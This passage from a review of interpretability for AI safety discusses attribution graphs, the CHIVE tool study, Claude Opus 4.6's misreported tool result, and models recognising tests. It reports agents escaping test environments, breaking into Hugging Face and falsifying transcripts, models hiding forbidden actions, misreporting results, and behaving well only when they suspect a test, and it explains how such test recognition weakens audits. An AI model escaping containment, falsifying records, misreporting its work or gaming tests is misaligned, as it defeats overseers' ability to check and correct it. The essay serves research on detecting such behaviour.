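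- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words.
- A sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features with their labels.

Karvonen and colleagues found that none of the tools improved the agent's performance. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the agent had an AUROC of 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, where 0.5 is guessing. They also found no benefit with a second target model or with agents from two other companies.

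The experiment did not include attribution graphs, but there is some reason to think they might do better. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they included a causal link between the two for only 3 of the 479 questions examined in which the edit changed the behavior. An edge in an attribution graph represents this kind of link, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that recovering such links may require access to a model's circuits or weights.

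However, a graph explains one token, while many of these behaviors extend over a whole reply. The graph would also have the gaps described earlier, especially for behavior that depends on attention. Public transcoders exist for both models in the study, so researchers could run the comparison.

The result also affects how much we can conclude from the hidden-aim study. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behavior. Karvonen and colleagues note that planted behavior often shows up as a concept that does not belong in the conversation, such as an invented Oxford study during a question about soup. In natural behavior, the cause is usually something visible in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which of many visible things mattered. Success with a planted aim may therefore be weak evidence that the tools can explain misbehavior that arises on its own.

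Most of the behaviors in this test were simple, and anyone with access to the model could check the answers by running the edited prompt. Developers mainly want these tools for questions whose answers nobody can check that way. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now. For example, a developer might report that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the permission, which is a claim about what the model would do in a different situation.

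### Circuit tracing before a model's release

Developers have begun to use attribution graphs when assessing new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a case in which the model misreported a tool's result. The tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive.

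Anthropic built an attribution graph using crosscoders instead of cross-layer transcoders. It showed two competing mechanisms. One used the tool's result and promoted 492. The stronger one used an answer the model had calculated from the question before calling the tool, and promoted 491. Anthropic concluded that the model misreported the result because of this earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

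But the model did seem to detect the discrepancy after it had written the answer. Features for deception and false information then became active. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

The graph helped distinguish between two explanations that would produce the same output, and the difference matters for safety. But the graph covers only one conversation. Anthropic's account of the case describes no intervention to confirm the mechanism and gives no estimate of how many other misreports have the same cause.

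The explanation was also easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and both models' first guess was right in all ten attempts. The graph therefore provided evidence for one of the obvious explanations but did not reveal a new one.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated this exercise with rhyme planning. One model included planning among its first three guesses in eight of ten attempts, and the other did so every time. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, believe that their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. The exercise doesn't settle whether such mechanisms could be guessed in advance, because the rhyme finding had been public since March 2025 and may have been in both models' training data.

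Attribution graphs were a small part of the assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied mostly on behavioral evidence, including reports from trial use, tests by outside organizations, and automated audits of thousands of transcripts. It also used other methods of reading the model's activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that one such method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

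Investigators don't always have the access these methods require. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated mainly by reading about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the ones it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications.

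Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Reading the model's internals would have been most useful here, because its written record was unreliable, but building an attribution graph requires running the model.

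### How much a clean result is worth

Lindsey and colleagues regard their case studies as existence proofs. The best argument for this view is that one example can settle some safety questions. If a developer claims that a model's written reasoning always reflects its computation, the cosine problem refutes the claim. This holds even though the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, as long as the successful cases are sound.

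A search that finds nothing is worth much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. An audit with attribution graphs would expose a dangerous model 30% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

If the audit could expose 99% of dangerous models, the same clean result would lower the chance to about 0.1%. This is why Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem would justify only a very modest update. Nobody knows the true detection rate for misalignment that arises naturally. Examining more graphs of the same prompts is also not a simple way to raise that rate, because several circuits can produce the same behavior and a harmful one may be inactive on all of those prompts.

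Lindsey and colleagues call the method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to understand models. They value it partly because it can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to test for, and they expect such mechanisms to become harder to guess as models improve. The guessing exercise by Karvonen and colleagues most directly challenges this argument, since it suggests that AI models can already propose many of the right explanations without looking inside the model being studied.

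### Partial understanding as one layer of evidence

Others think interpretability can be useful without being complete. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current approach is on course to detect deception with high reliability. He recommended using interpretability alongside other safeguards, so that one might catch deception that another missed.

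In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had therefore moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could help solve directly, with experiments to measure their progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognize when it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

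Layers of checks help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of dangerous models. If the failures are independent, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of dangerous models pass all three. If every check misses the same models, perhaps because those models recognize tests, 20% pass. A method that examines a model's internals is therefore most valuable if it catches dangerous models that behavioral tests miss, even if it isn't very accurate overall.

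In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic combines evidence to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It supports this with four more cautious claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training processes it used, and its alignment assessment. It also argues that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several kinds of evidence at once.

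Researchers who take the pragmatic approach measure progress on tasks with known answers, but a tool that succeeds on those may fail on the problems that matter. On CHIVE, one such task, three widely used tools added nothing. A pragmatist could fairly reply that this result is a reason to run such tests, since they reveal a tool's weaknesses before anyone depends on it.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027 and its new priorities

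Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more ambitious goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for something like a brain scan for models that would reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power. He thought the work was urgent because very powerful AI could arrive before interpretability was ready.

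Detecting most problems is a weaker goal than verifying a model on every input, but it is still hard to tell when a developer has reached it. To calculate a detection rate, researchers need models with known problems. They can plant the problems, as in the hidden-aim study, but a tool that finds 90% of planted problems might find a much smaller share of natural ones. The published evidence from 2026 does not show reliable detection of either kind.

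Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. By December 2026, the team was giving more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to basic research on how models think and generalize.

One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to explain why.

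Attribution graphs are better suited to explaining incidents than to monitoring. An investigator already has the prompt, so it matters less that a graph covers only one. Monitoring requires checking a huge number of outputs as they appear. At a minute per graph, tracing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take almost 17 hours, and someone would still have to interpret the results.

### Whether reverse engineering is the right aim

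*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, says the field aims to completely specify a network's computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. According to *Reverse engineering*, an overview of this research, the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full-time.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this aim is a mistake. They say a complex system's behavior emerges from interactions among a vast number of parts, and a huge model may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. They recommend starting at a higher level, with representations spread over many neurons, which researchers can identify and change without tracing every connection.

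Lindsey and colleagues provide some support for this argument. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple situations, and they say a faithful description seems to need an overwhelmingly large graph. The addition study and the other clear successes cover narrow tasks.

A safety question may not require a complete description of the model. Anthropic only needed to separate two mechanisms to explain the misreported tool result in Opus 4.6. Working at a higher level doesn't remove the difficulty, and higher-level methods have done better at changing behavior than at explaining it. In the CHIVE experiment, for example, tools that read a model's representations without tracing its circuits failed to show which representations caused the behavior.

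Others accept that people will never be able to read a full explanation and conclude that verification needs a new theory. The Alignment Research Center's program addresses the objection that full explanations are too long to read, but it doesn't yet work even for very small trained networks, and it still leaves the problem of how to specify what counts as failure.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. A single graph can support an existence claim, and a collection of imperfect methods can lower the estimated risk. Neither can show that no input will cause a failure. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument matters most for that last claim, if establishing it depends on a person understanding the whole model.

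### Generalizing from cases in medicine

Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology and their tools to a microscope. Biologists and doctors have learned a great deal from individual cases, so by analogy it seems that single graphs could lead to general knowledge.

In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could hold a conversation but could not form lasting memories of new events. Researchers inferred that people in general need this part of the brain to form such memories, and studies of other patients and of animals supported the inference. Even before those studies, the inference was reasonable because human brains have much the same layout.

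Interpretability researchers have some advantages over researchers who study brains. Every prompt passes through exactly the same weights, whereas no two brains are identical. Researchers can also copy a model, repeat an experiment under identical conditions and change one feature at a time. But a model can use different mechanisms for two prompts, just as one person can solve two problems in different ways, and an attribution graph describes the model's computation on only one prompt.

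Differences in how models produce rhymes suggest that findings also transfer less well between models than between people, perhaps because two language models have less in common than two human brains.

Doctors also treat evidence of harm differently from evidence of safety. In 1961, the obstetrician William McBride reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that women who had taken thalidomide were having babies with severe malformations. A few cases were enough to raise the alarm, but no number of individual reports of healthy babies would have established that the drug was safe.

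To support a claim that a drug is safe, researchers run trials on many patients and keep watching for rare harms after the drug is approved. By the 3/n rule, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Interpretability has many studies that resemble case reports, but few that, like a trial, have a stated population, a random sample and a result for every member of the sample. The swaps between state capitals and the large test of rhyme planning in Qwen 3 come closest to trials.

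### When the model recognizes the test

Trials work because a drug has the same chemical effect whether or not anyone is studying it. Patients do sometimes react to being examined. Some people's blood pressure rises in a clinic, for example, but this reaction doesn't depend on what the doctor hopes to find, and having them wear a monitor at home removes most of it.

A misaligned model could behave well because it recognized a test, and disguising tests better might only lead it to look for subtler clues. By late 2026, developers' own assessments indicated that leading models often suspected they were being tested.

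Tests provide weaker evidence about a model's behavior in ordinary use if the model can tell them apart from ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it classifies a prompt as a test, and it classifies 95% of a developer's 10,000 test prompts that way. Only the other 500 provide evidence about how it behaves otherwise. If it behaves well on all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is 3/500, or 0.6%, rather than the 0.03% that would apply if all 10,000 prompts counted. If it classifies every test prompt as a test, the developer learns nothing about its behavior in ordinary use.

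Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

Henry argues that a model can defeat testing by behaving differently when watched, but that this does not obviously defeat attempts to read its internals. This is partly right, because a model can keep its suspicion of being tested out of what it writes and still represent it internally, as the audit of Opus 4.6 found. But a graph of a test prompt describes what the model computes during the test. If recognizing the test keeps a harmful mechanism inactive, the graph will omit that mechanism.

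Interpretability can still help by showing whether suspicion of a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits and another model scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The scores are also causal claims based on reading internal activity, a kind of evidence that performed poorly in the CHIVE experiment.

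Researchers can get better evidence by suppressing the model's representation of being tested, repeating the test and comparing the results. Anthropic ran audits of this kind on Opus 4.6. If behavior gets worse under suppression, the original results were too favorable. If it stays the same, the developer has some reason to trust the original results, provided that the suppression removed that representation and did not push the model into a state it would never reach in use.

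Even a successful intervention of this kind removes only the model's belief that it is being tested. A model that misbehaves when it detects the year 2032 would still pass the test, because the intervention does not make it believe that the year is 2032.
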